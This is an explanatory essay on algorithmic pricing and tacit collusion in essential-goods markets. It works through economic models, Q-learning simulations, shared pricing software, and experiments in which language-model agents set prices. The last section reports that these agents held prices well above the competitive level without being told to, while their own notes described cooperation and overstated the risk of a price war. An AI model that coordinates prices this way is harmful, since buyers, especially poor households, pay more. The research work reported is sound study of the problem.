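# Should Autonomous Pricing Agents Be Kept Out of Markets for Essential Goods?

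## Pricing agents, tacit collusion and essential goods

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to recommend or set prices. Airlines and hotels have priced this way for decades, and sellers of homes, fuel, food and medicines increasingly do so too. An autonomous pricing agent chooses and changes prices in pursuit of a goal such as profit, without a person approving each price. Economists and competition authorities worry that when rival sellers use such software, prices may settle above the competitive level even though the sellers have made no agreement that the law could punish. Households cannot put off buying essential goods such as food and shelter, so one possible response is to keep pricing agents out of the markets for these goods.

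The proposal is unclear because most of its terms are loosely defined. "Pricing algorithm" can mean a one-line rule in a marketplace seller's account or a chatbot with control over a company's whole price list.

### Four kinds of pricing software

The simplest pricing software follows fixed rules. Online sellers call these tools repricers, and a typical rule is to go one cent below the cheapest rival but never below some floor. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on a commercial repricer. The settings are a starting price and what to do when the seller's offer wins the sale, when it loses, and when the computed price falls outside the permitted range. A person chooses the rule, and the program applies it using only the seller's own price and a rival's publicly visible price. The program does not learn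 from results, and only a person can change the rule. The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) uses this point to distinguish rule-based software from learning software. Repricers remain far more common in online retail than learning systems. Sellers sometimes have help writing the rule, however. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that vendors supply ready-made strategies and warnings about "price wars", and that a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale has its own reasons to prefer high prices.

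Other systems learn by trial and error. The program tries a price, records the profit, and shifts towards the prices that have been most profitable. The seller sets the goal and the range of prices, and a statistical update rule picks the price. Many of these learners need only their own past profits as data, while others also use rivals' prices. They can be very slow. In the simulated two-seller markets of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), learners that used only their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds of pricing to settle near the competitive level. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 270 years to reach the lower figure, so anyone using such a learner in a real shop would presumably have to train it in simulation first.

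Shared pricing software is a product that one supplier provides to several competing sellers. Sometimes it only recommends a price, which a manager accepts or rejects; sometimes the sellers let it set the price. Its distinctive feature is that the supplier may pool its clients' actual prices, occupancy or sales, which no outsider could see. A joint study by the French and German competition authorities, summarised in the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), distinguishes alignment of code (rivals use the same or a similar method) from alignment of data (rivals' information goes into a common pool or trains a common model). A product can have either or both. It may use a fixed rule or a learning system, since "shared" refers only to who supplies the software and to whom.

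Language-model agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The seller states the objective in ordinary words instead of programming a pricing rule. The seller also chooses what data the agent works from. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the raw history of prices, including rivals' prices, and gave others a summary of their own profits along with notes they had written in earlier rounds. Some vendors offer agents that prepare price changes for a human operator to approve. In other arrangements, the agent posts a price every round or draws up a set of probabilities from which ordinary code picks prices for the next 25 rounds. A language model can also write a fixed pricing rule that then runs without it, as in simulations that Hillenbrand and colleagues ran alongside their experiment with people. An inspector who later examined that seller's computer would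 find only an ordinary repricer, with no sign that a language model had written the rule.

### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

The market in that experiment is small enough to serve as an example. Suppose two shops sell identical cartons of milk, which for simplicity cost them nothing. The price must be a whole number from 2 to 10. One customer comes each day, buys one carton from the cheaper shop, and tosses a coin if the prices are equal.

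If we consider only a single day and both shops charge 10, each earns 5 on average, but a shop that drops to 9 gets the customer for certain and earns 9. Undercutting is also profitable at every lower price down to 3, where sharing the customer brings 1.5 on average and cutting to 2 brings 2. When both charge 2, neither may go lower, and a shop that goes higher sells nothing. So 2 is the competitive price, at which no seller can gain within a single period by changing only its own price. Economists call this the one-period Nash equilibrium. Someone who owned both shops would charge 10, the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above 2 is supracompetitive.

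The competitive price can be higher than cost. In the example it is 2 and the cost is zero, because the rules allow nothing lower. In real markets, differences between products have a similar effect. If one shop is nearer, or one brand tastes better, its owner can charge more than cost without losing every customer, however hard everyone competes. A high margin is therefore weak evidence of a supracompetitive price. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate the competitive price, and much of the disagreement over real markets is about that estimate.

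### Explicit and tacit collusion

The two shops will compete again tomorrow, so they have a way to keep the price at 10. They can explicitly collude by agreeing on the price. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), two merchants discuss such a deal in a tavern but decide not to risk it because it is illegal. The shops can also collude tacitly, without any agreement or communication. Each keeps its price at 10 because it expects the other to respond to any cut with its own, so one day's gain would be followed by many days of low prices. The customer pays 10 under both kinds of collusion.

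The law nevertheless forbids agreements to fix prices and mostly permits tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. An agreement is an act separate from pricing, so a statute can define it and a court can find evidence of it. Without one, a court can see only that a seller looked at a rival's price and then set its own, which sellers also do when they compete hard. According to the OECD's summary of European law, an infringement requires some meeting of minds, and firms may adapt to what rivals do or will probably do as long as each decides independently. A ban on tacit collusion would also have to specify what sellers should do instead, and telling them to ignore their competitors would not lower prices. This reasoning developed when people set prices and presumably found it hard to keep them high without an agreement. If software makes that easy, the gap in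 the law matters more.

The type of software does not settle whether a case is unlawful collusion. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the deal. They were an ordinary cartel, even though software set the prices. Cases in which rivals share software are harder to classify, because a common supplier can pass information between sellers who never speak. Much then depends on whose confidential data the software uses and what the sellers knew. When agents reach high prices without any contact, Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a particular meaning in competition law. Most economists do call this pattern of prices "tacit collusion", but they don't mean that anybody broke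 the law.

### Three complaints that are easily confused

Public anger about pricing software is often about personalised or dynamic pricing rather than collusion. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means charging individual customers different prices based on data about them. Dynamic pricing means changing prices often as demand, stocks or rivals' prices change. Each of the three practices can occur without the other two.

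Suppose a town has two supermarkets, and a dozen eggs would cost $4 if they competed. In the first case, both charge every shopper $5, month after month, because each expects the other to match any cut. This is tacit collusion, and it involves no personal data and hardly any price changes all year. In the second case, one supermarket charges a fixed $4.50 to shoppers whose loyalty-card records suggest that they never compare prices and a fixed $3.50 to those who do, while its rival competes as before. In the third case, electronic shelf labels move the price between $3.70 and $4.30 during the day as stocks run down, but the average stays at $4 and every shopper at the shelf at a given moment pays the same. Shoppers may find this maddening, and the CMA worries about people who feel blindsided by sudden changes or pressed into snap decisions, but the supermarkets have not colluded or used customers'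 records.

Recent American laws target prices based on personal data, as in the second supermarket. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill that lets the city fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation if it uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Genuine discounts and loyalty programmes stay legal, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). New Jersey's grocery law also concerns prices based on personal data, whether a shop collects it online or through cameras and sensors in the aisles, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). As described, neither measure would apply to the $5 eggs. The New York Times headline posted by the privacy group EPIC, *New York City Will Ban Companies From Setting Variable Prices*, could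 easily mislead readers on this point, because it fits the moving shelf labels better than it fits the bill.

The complaints can overlap. Firms may feed the same software both market data and customer data, as the Competition Bureau concedes, and outsiders then struggle to tell dynamic from personalised pricing. But collusion is the only one of the three that needs more than one seller, so a remedy for it has to change how sellers respond to each other, which a rule about customers' data does not do.

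### What makes a good essential

An essential good is one that people cannot easily go without, so total demand falls little when all sellers raise their prices. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. The milk example is the extreme case, because the customer buys one carton at any price up to 10. Since raising the price to 10 loses no sales, the monopoly price is far above the competitive price, and the whole difference, 8 on every carton, passes from the customer to the shops. With an ordinary good, many customers would stop buying well before the price reached 10, which would give them some protection.

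The other mark of an essential good is that it takes up a large share of poor households' budgets. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, the poorest fifth of American households spent $5,498 on food in 2024, or 33.0% of their pre-tax income, while the richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4%. The difference is real, but measuring food spending against income exaggerates it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) puts the poorest fifth's average income in 2025 at $18,125 and its average spending at $37,935, so many of these households must live partly on savings, loans or money that the survey does not count as income. As a share of total spending, food comes to roughly 14% for the poorest fifth and 11% for the richest (this mixes the two years, which hardly matters here). The same caution applies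 to the figure in *Lower-Income Households Now Spend 95% of Their Pre-Tax Income on Basic Needs*, from the National Women's Law Center, an American advocacy group. British evidence on total spending avoids the problem and points the same way. *The bare necessities* (Pittaway and Try, 2025) found that essentials take up more of households' spending than they used to, and that low-income households' spending on them has risen most.

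Rent, fuel, food and medicines do not all meet these two tests equally well. Housing is the largest item in the average American budget, at 33.9% of spending in 2025. Gasoline and other motor fuels took about 3%, and drugs less than 1%, or $672 a household. Medicines are essential because some patients cannot do without them, which an average over mostly healthy households does not show.

A deeper difficulty is that the definition applies to categories, while people buy particular products. A tenant can turn down one flat but still needs housing. A driver can pass one filling station but still needs fuel this week, though over some years he might move house or buy a different car. Shoppers readily switch brands of cereal. A patient can often change pharmacy, and sometimes manufacturer, but may have no substitute for the drug itself. Demand can therefore respond sharply when one seller raises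 its price and barely at all when every seller does. The customer in the milk example would leave either shop over a difference of 1, but would pay 10 if both charged it. She is very well protected while the shops compete and has no protection if they stop. This makes collusion over essential goods more harmful when it happens, but does not by itself make it more likely.

The categories also have unclear boundaries. To cover only goods whose demand barely responds to price, legislators would need an elasticity for every product. In practice, they will write "groceries" or "residential rent" into the law, which will also cover many things nobody needs, such as champagne and penthouses.

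### What an exclusion would exclude

A categorical exclusion keeps pricing agents out of a market regardless of how they behave. It could take three forms. The first would ban all pricing software, even a corner shop's automated rule for matching a supermarket's prices. The second would ban only autonomous decisions, so software could recommend prices but a person would have to approve each one. The third would ban pricing software that sellers share, but let each seller use its own tools.

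These forms cover different sellers. Requiring human approval stops an agent from posting prices directly, but it lets a landlord's manager accept two hundred recommendations from a shared product with one click. It is also unclear whether this requirement allows an ordinary repricer, since a person approved the rule but never saw the individual prices. A ban on shared software would stop the landlord's product, but not two grocers who each run a separate agent, even if those agents keep prices up by watching each other. If both grocers built their agents on the same company's language model, the drafter has to decide whether they share a supplier. The grocers don't use a common pricing product or pool data, but the same model may well respond in the same way to the same events.

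Finally, the competitive price is a poor baseline for judging pricing software, because almost any real market looks bad against it, with or without software. People could watch a rival's price board and decline to undercut it long before anyone automated the job. Exclusion would also remove some of the benefits that the CMA attributes to algorithmic pricing, which include lower costs, easier entry for new sellers and quicker adjustment to supply disruptions. The serious alternatives are conduct rules, which permit the software but forbid or require particular practices (no pooling of competitors' confidential data, for instance), and monitoring, in which an authority tests the software or watches the resulting prices. The question for each form of exclusion and each market is therefore whether buyers, especially poor buyers, would pay less if the law excluded the software than if it allowed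 it under conduct rules or monitoring.

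## How software can hold prices up without an agreement

### The gain today and the loss tomorrow

Suppose one of the two milk shops cuts its price from 10 to 9 and earns 9 that day instead of its usual 5. The next morning the other shop notices, drops its price to 2, and keeps it there. The first shop can then do no better than charge 2 as well, so each shop earns 1 a day from then on, and the first shop has gained 4 once but loses 4 every day afterwards.

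Whether the cut was worth making depends on how much the shop values later profits. Economists express this with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 tomorrow is worth d today, the same profit a day later is worth d × d, and so on. A steady daily profit that starts today and never ends is worth that profit divided by 1 − d. If both shops keep the price up, each therefore has C/(1 − d), where C is the collusive profit. A shop that undercuts gets the deviation profit D today and the competitive profit N on every later day, which together are worth D + dN/(1 − d). Keeping the price up is at least as good when

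d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

For the milk shops, this patience condition gives a threshold of (9 − 5)/(9 − 1), or 0.5. A third shop would raise the threshold to 0.68, because each shop's share of the collusive profit would shrink while the gain from taking the whole market would barely change. The other shop's response is also believable, because 2 is the competitive price and staying there costs it nothing extra.

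### What changes when buyers cannot go without

Real products differ a little, and real buyers sometimes go without. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model with both features, known as the logit model. Two sellers each offer a product of quality 2, in money terms, that costs 1 to supply. Going without (the "outside option") is worth 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 measures how much buyers' tastes vary, and the smaller it is, the more buyers switch over a small difference in price. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

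exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + exp(0/0.25)]

where exp(x) means e to the power x and the last term represents the buyers who go without. A seller's profit is its price less 1, times its share.

Two pricing rules follow from this by calculus. A seller that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit by charging 1 + 0.25/(1 − its own share). A single owner of both sellers would maximize total profit by charging 1 + 0.25/(the share of buyers who buy nothing). Each benchmark is the price that its rule gives back when both sellers already charge it.

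At a price of 1.473, each seller's exponential is exp(2.108) = 8.23, so each gets 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1) = 0.471 of the buyers. The first rule gives 1 + 0.25/0.529 = 1.473, so this is the competitive price. At 1.925, the exponential is exp(0.3) = 1.35, each seller gets 0.365 of the buyers, and 0.270 buy nothing. The second rule gives 1.925 again, so this is the monopoly price. If the rival stays there, the most profitable cut is to 1.66, which brings in 3.87/(3.87 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.622 of the buyers and a profit of 0.4117. The patience condition is then (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.39, close to the figure of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues report.

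If going without is worse for buyers, at −1 instead of 0, only the last term of the formula changes, from 1 to exp(−4) = 0.018. At a price of 1.499, each seller has 0.4994 of the buyers, and the first rule returns the same price. The second rule settles at 2.729, where each seller has 0.428 of the buyers and 0.145 go without. A seller cutting its price from there does best at 2.30, where it gets 0.807 of the buyers. The patience condition becomes (1.0478 − 0.7394)/(1.0478 − 0.2494), or 0.39 again.

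| | Going without is worth 0 | Going without is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 2.73 |
| Best price for undercutting a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| Each seller's profit at the competitive price | 0.2229 | 0.2494 |
| Each seller's profit at the monopoly price | 0.3375 | 0.7394 |
| Profit of a seller that undercuts | 0.4117 | 1.0478 |
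| Buyers who go without at the monopoly price | 27% | 14% |
| Patience threshold | 0.393 | 0.386 |

The competitive price hardly moves because only 6% of buyers were going without at that price, and the sellers are still competing with each other. The monopoly price rises steeply because going without was the only thing that limited it. The extra profit from coordinating more than quadruples, from 0.115 to 0.490 per seller, but the gain from undercutting grows in almost the same proportion, so the threshold stays where it was. If going without is worth −3, the monopoly price reaches 4.53 and the threshold rises to 0.42.

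So necessity makes coordination much more profitable but not much easier to sustain. This result comes from only one model, in which a seller can serve every buyer it attracts, and a landlord with few empty flats cannot do that. Sellers may also try harder to coordinate when there is more profit to gain, for example by paying for better software, and the threshold does not account for this.

### Frequent repricing

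The discount factor, d, depends on how long a period lasts. With an annual interest rate of 3.7% and a new price every day, d is about 0.9999, far above 0.39, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) note in *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of Calvano and colleagues. With hourly repricing, d would be even closer to 1. When rivals can respond faster, a seller that undercuts them has less time to profit from it. In the first column of the table, one period of undercutting brings in an extra 0.074 and each later period at the competitive price costs 0.115, so a price war of a single period wipes out the gain.

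Sellers can meet this condition without fast software. At the same interest rate, a seller who changed prices once a year would have a discount factor of 0.96. In this model, undercutting would be profitable only if the rival took about 26 years or more to respond. In practice, sellers are less patient than the interest rate implies, since a rival may fail to notice a cut or may leave the market. Software that reads posted prices all day removes much of the risk that a rival will miss a cut. But human sellers have long been patient enough to meet the condition, and they still often compete. The analysis is different if one seller can always reprice faster than the other.

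Reaching a high price is harder than sustaining it. Under the patience condition, a high price can last once each seller expects the other to defend it. But the competitive price is equally stable, and so are many prices in between. Two people who are not allowed to talk to each other have to settle on one of these prices and on what counts as departing from it. Can software do this by trial and error?

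### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method from 1989 that is primitive compared with the pricing software now on sale. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In the main experiment, a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

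After each period the program changes one cell:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + d × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. If α = 0.15, d = 0.95, the old value is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best next value is 6.00, then the new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.70) = 5.15. The formula contains no term for the rival's profit and no instruction to cooperate. The program also has to try prices that look poor, so it starts by picking prices at random and does so less and less often. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, two choices in three were still random after 100,000 periods.

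They ran pairs of these programs in the logit market described above, with 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. They measured profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. The pairs ended up with 70% to 90% of the possible extra profit. That share fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when a rival entered and left the market at random.

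To test whether the high profits reflected tacit collusion, since two badly trained programs might also have got stuck at high prices, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other typically cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then returned to their old level over five to seven periods. For instance, the program that had not been forced to cut lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The program forced to cut ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Profits were close to competitive levels when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made it impossible to respond to a cut, and when d was lowered to 0.35, just below the theoretical threshold.

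The programs learned slowly. The researchers stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and in the middle of their range of settings this took 850,000 periods on average. That is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. The researchers acknowledged this and called their conclusions tentative. They suggested that firms might train programs in simulation beforehand, and tested the idea by pairing each trained program with one it had not trained with. Much of what each program had learned was specific to its original partner, so the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, but it then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

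### Slow learners that a rival can exploit

Den Boer and colleagues argue that none of this is cause for alarm. They calculate that with d = 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit, and the collusive profits arrive hundreds of thousands of periods later. In the first 165 periods, the program chooses its price at random all but about once. It earns 0.28 a period during that time, more than the competitive profit of 0.22, but only because most of the 15 prices it can choose from are above the competitive price. If those prices were centred on the competitive price, random choice would earn only 0.17.

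They also doubt that the high prices rested on threats. To check, they limited the sellers to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that they could list every possible strategy. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 43% settled on mutually optimal strategies that reward high prices and respond to a cut. About 53% settled on strategies that were not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. The researchers then constructed a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium but still produces the familiar pattern (a cut, a low-price response, a return to the high price, and a loss for whoever cut). The forced-cut test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that in nearly every session one particular cut would not have raised the seller's profit, which is hard to dismiss as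 an artefact of averaging, but another strategy might have done so.

Their last objection is that a rival using a different program can exploit a Q-learner, so a sensible firm would test its program against more than a copy of itself. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known method that favours prices in proportion to what they have earned and keeps no record of the rival's behaviour. With d at 0.9999, a Q-learner facing another Q-learner got 49% of the possible extra profit, about what it would get by choosing prices from that menu at random. Against Exp3 it got 26%, while the Exp3 seller got 62%. Each firm would therefore want to abandon Q-learning if the other used it. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further and suggests that two firms would practically need a cartel agreement to start the same program at the same time with the same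 settings.

The objection about training time is a convincing answer to the fear that a shop might install a simple learning program and drift into collusion by accident, but it is less convincing as general reassurance. The 165-period horizon follows from a discount factor of 0.95, which would be extremely impatient for a firm that reprices daily. At 0.9999 the horizon is about 84,500 periods, which is still too short for the training that Calvano and colleagues needed, but by a factor of ten instead of several thousand. The researchers who raise the objection also expect that someone could build a more capable program that learns to collude. The objection does not apply to a language-model agent, because such an agent does not start from an empty table.

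### Threats or failure to learn

Better programs should keep prices high more reliably if the programs' high prices came from threats, but should bring them down if they came from poor learning. Although buyers pay the same in the meantime, the difference matters a good deal to a regulator.

Several studies point to poor learning as a cause of high prices. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If it tries a low price when its rival's is lower still, it sells little, records a poor result, and may not return to that price for a long time. As den Boer and colleagues recount, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had their programs also work out what every other price would have earned in the same period. With that one change, prices went to the competitive level. The calculation requires some idea of how demand responds, but a seller who can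 see its rival's price and knows its own customers often has one.

In experiments, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced what they call "seemingly collusive" outcomes to insufficient exploration. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, add that the programs in that line of work kept too little information about the past to make a threat. They also describe a result by Karsten Hansen and colleagues about two identical programs with no randomness. Because such programs always experiment in step, neither ever learns what happens when it alone cuts its price.

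Neither poor learning nor threats can explain all the findings. When Calvano and colleagues took away their programs' memory, prices were near-competitive, which poor learning cannot easily explain because those programs learned by the same method. Threats cannot explain den Boer's many high-price pairs that were not in equilibrium. Both probably contributed to the results of the original experiment, but nobody has established in what proportions for the full menu of 15 prices. Both explanations assume that sellers who optimise competently and make no threats will end up at competitive prices.

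### High prices with no threats at all

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that this assumption is false. In their model, two sellers with no costs sell identical goods at prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Total demand does not fall as prices rise, which makes the product an extreme case of an essential good. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

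One seller installs a "no-regret" program, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned, given what the rival actually did. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it seems harmless. The other seller draws its price at random each period from a fixed range and never reacts to anything.

Suppose the random seller draws its price evenly from 0 to 1. If the learning seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the program will settle near that price. Charging almost nothing would win nearly every sale but bring in very little. At 0.5, the learning seller earns an average of 0.25 per period. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition should have driven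 the price to nearly zero.

The second seller can do even better than random pricing. When the researchers numerically computed the most profitable fixed distribution of prices, each seller earned about 0.37 and buyers paid about 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price. The second seller never responds to the other's prices, so it cannot punish anyone, and the learning program only searches for its own best price, so no threat is holding prices up. If the learning program also has a slightly stronger property, that it could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of its prices with another, the arrangement is an equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to any other program.

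The price stays up because the random seller commits to its random prices, which gives the learner no reason to go below 0.5. With the learner at 0.5, the random seller would earn far more in the short run by always charging 0.49, but the learner would then lower its own price, and the two would be back in ordinary competition.

The same paper contains a more reassuring theorem, which shows that prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers use learning methods from a large standard family. However, the proof allows for an enormous number of rounds. Its bound includes k^(3k), where k is the number of available prices. For 20 prices, this is about 10^78.

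*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), which proposes a statistical audit of pricing programs, replies that an inspector who examined both sellers would catch the one that manipulates the learner. In the example above, that seller passes up nearly 0.5 a period and earns 0.125, which an inspector could easily see in its records. An inspector who examined only the learner would find nothing wrong. A law against programs that make threats would not cover either seller, even though their customers would pay far more than the competitive price.

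### One designer for competing sellers

In the cases discussed so far, each seller has had its own program. When competitors buy pricing software from the same supplier, one designer decides how all of them will price, and competition authorities have worried that the designer would build in a markup. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, asked whether that would be in the designer's interest. In his model, the designer earns money from licence fees, not from the goods. The software detects changes in demand that sellers cannot, and two competing sellers decide independently whether to buy it.

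A seller will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it, given that its rival has the software. A built-in markup raises the profit of a seller who buys the software, but it also raises the profit of one who refuses, because that seller can undercut an expensive rival. A markup above the competitive average price would raise the refuser's profit more than the buyer's, making the software harder to sell. In Harrington's model, the average price therefore stays at the competitive level.

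The designer can also raise the software's value by making prices respond more strongly to demand. A seller without the software cannot tell when demand is strong, so it cannot take advantage of the higher prices at those times. Suppose a seller loses 2 units of sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains 1 for each unit its rival adds. If two sellers could observe demand and wrote their own software, each would raise its price by a third of any increase in demand. A designer supplying both sellers would have each raise its price by half of the increase. Prices would then be higher when demand is strong and lower when it is weak, but the average price would be the same. Buyers lose overall because they buy more when the price is high. The effect grows as the products become more alike, which is when competition would otherwise be strongest.

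In Harrington's earlier model, sellers had to use whatever price the software produced. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets sellers ignore that price. A seller wants to charge less than the recommended price when demand is strong and more when demand is weak. The designer can discourage this by threatening to withdraw the service from sellers who do not comply. The same threat could enforce a markup, but the designer earns more from fees by keeping the average price competitive and exaggerating how much prices move with demand. Harrington discloses that a defendant in private litigation over such software had retained him, and that no party to that litigation funded the study.

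Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, extend the analysis to pooled data. When the common software is allowed to use information about a rival's demand as well as the client's own, each seller's price responds more to both kinds of information, and sellers' prices move together more closely. These effects are stronger when sellers share a designer than when each designs its own software. Prices that move together are therefore poor evidence of a cartel, though they may still be bad for buyers.

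The result about average prices depends on some restrictions that Harrington places on the designer, partly because of competition law. The fee may not depend on clients' profits, and the software may not behave differently when it detects that a rival has also bought it. Without these restrictions, he notes, the designer could act as a cartel manager. Sellers can also give the designer that role by adopting the software together. In a later paper, Harrington (2025) finds that the designer then maximises their joint profit, and that adopters charge more on average than other sellers. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he allows that a designer may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices even without its clients' knowledge.

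Investigators could use real prices to test whether firms adopted pricing software jointly or independently. According to *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing* (2024), a blog post about Harrington's proposal, adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated their decisions to adopt, and should not depend on that number if they decided independently. An average that stays flat would be evidence against a cartel, but it would not show that the software is harmless, since buyers in the model lose from wider price swings even when the average price does not change.

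## Experiments with language-model pricing agents

A language model is already trained when a seller buys it, so it avoids the long learning period that Q-learning needs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested such models as pricing agents in the same two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

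### High prices from a plain instruction

Each seller had its own agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In every period the agent received its unit cost, a warning against prices above a high ceiling, and a record of up to 100 past periods. The record showed both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agent then wrote plans and insights and chose a price. The researchers returned these notes to it in the next period, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The agent never saw the demand formula, and nobody told it that its rival was a computer. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

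The instructions were in ordinary English and made long-run profit the top priority. The researchers compared two endings for them. In the first, they asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies but avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive exploration and noted that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. Neither ending mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods and took their results from the last 50 periods.

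The average price with the second ending was 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks, and the sellers earned 55% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. Prices with the first ending were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first ending agreed, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so missing information does not explain the difference. A shopkeeper could write either ending in good faith, and asking the model about the risk might not reveal it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a user into a cartel, it answered that it would not.

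Theory predicts that impatient sellers compete harder, so the researchers tried a third version, which kept the second ending but added that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, perhaps because the new phrase drew attention to the future when it was meant to play it down.

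In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using only the first ending. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, or 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. These results were less extreme than GPT-4's, but customers still paid well over the competitive price.

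### Price wars and retaliation

To find out why the agents did not undercut each other, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its price, so the researchers ran a test that would be impossible with human managers. They reset the 42 recorded sessions to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence advising against price cuts that might start a price war, deleted its insights, and let it choose again. Repeating this with three such sentences, both agents in each session and twelve starting periods gave 3,024 observations.

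The planted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average, which the researchers put at about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers deleted the agent's insights in both tests, so the deletion alone cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The text therefore affects the price, but one sentence moves it by less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly levels.

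The agents retaliated against price cuts, but mildly. With the first ending, an agent whose rival cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and by about 0.02 in total if the rival's cut lasted. Two sellers who correctly expected this response and maximised long-run profit would each charge 1 + 0.25/(1 − 1.2 × its share of buyers), or 1.56 when the share is 0.46, far below what these agents charged. The estimate averages over many small price changes and may understate the response to a large cut, but on these figures the agents' notes exaggerate the danger of a price war.

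Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also found little retaliation once prices had settled. He ran a four-seller version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05, using the cheapest models from four companies. After period 30, agents running on Google's Gemini responded to a rival's new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude did so 18% of the time. A seller that dropped from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But most of the undercuts Lee observed were probably much smaller, and a drop to 1.50 might have drawn a stronger response.

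Tacit collusion depends on sellers expecting retaliation, and planted sentences expressing that expectation raised prices a little. Much of the rest looks like a tendency to leave a price alone once it has stopped moving, even when it is bad for the sellers. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, the agents never came down from 3.00, the opening price of every Gemini agent in every run. Each seller in those four markets earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

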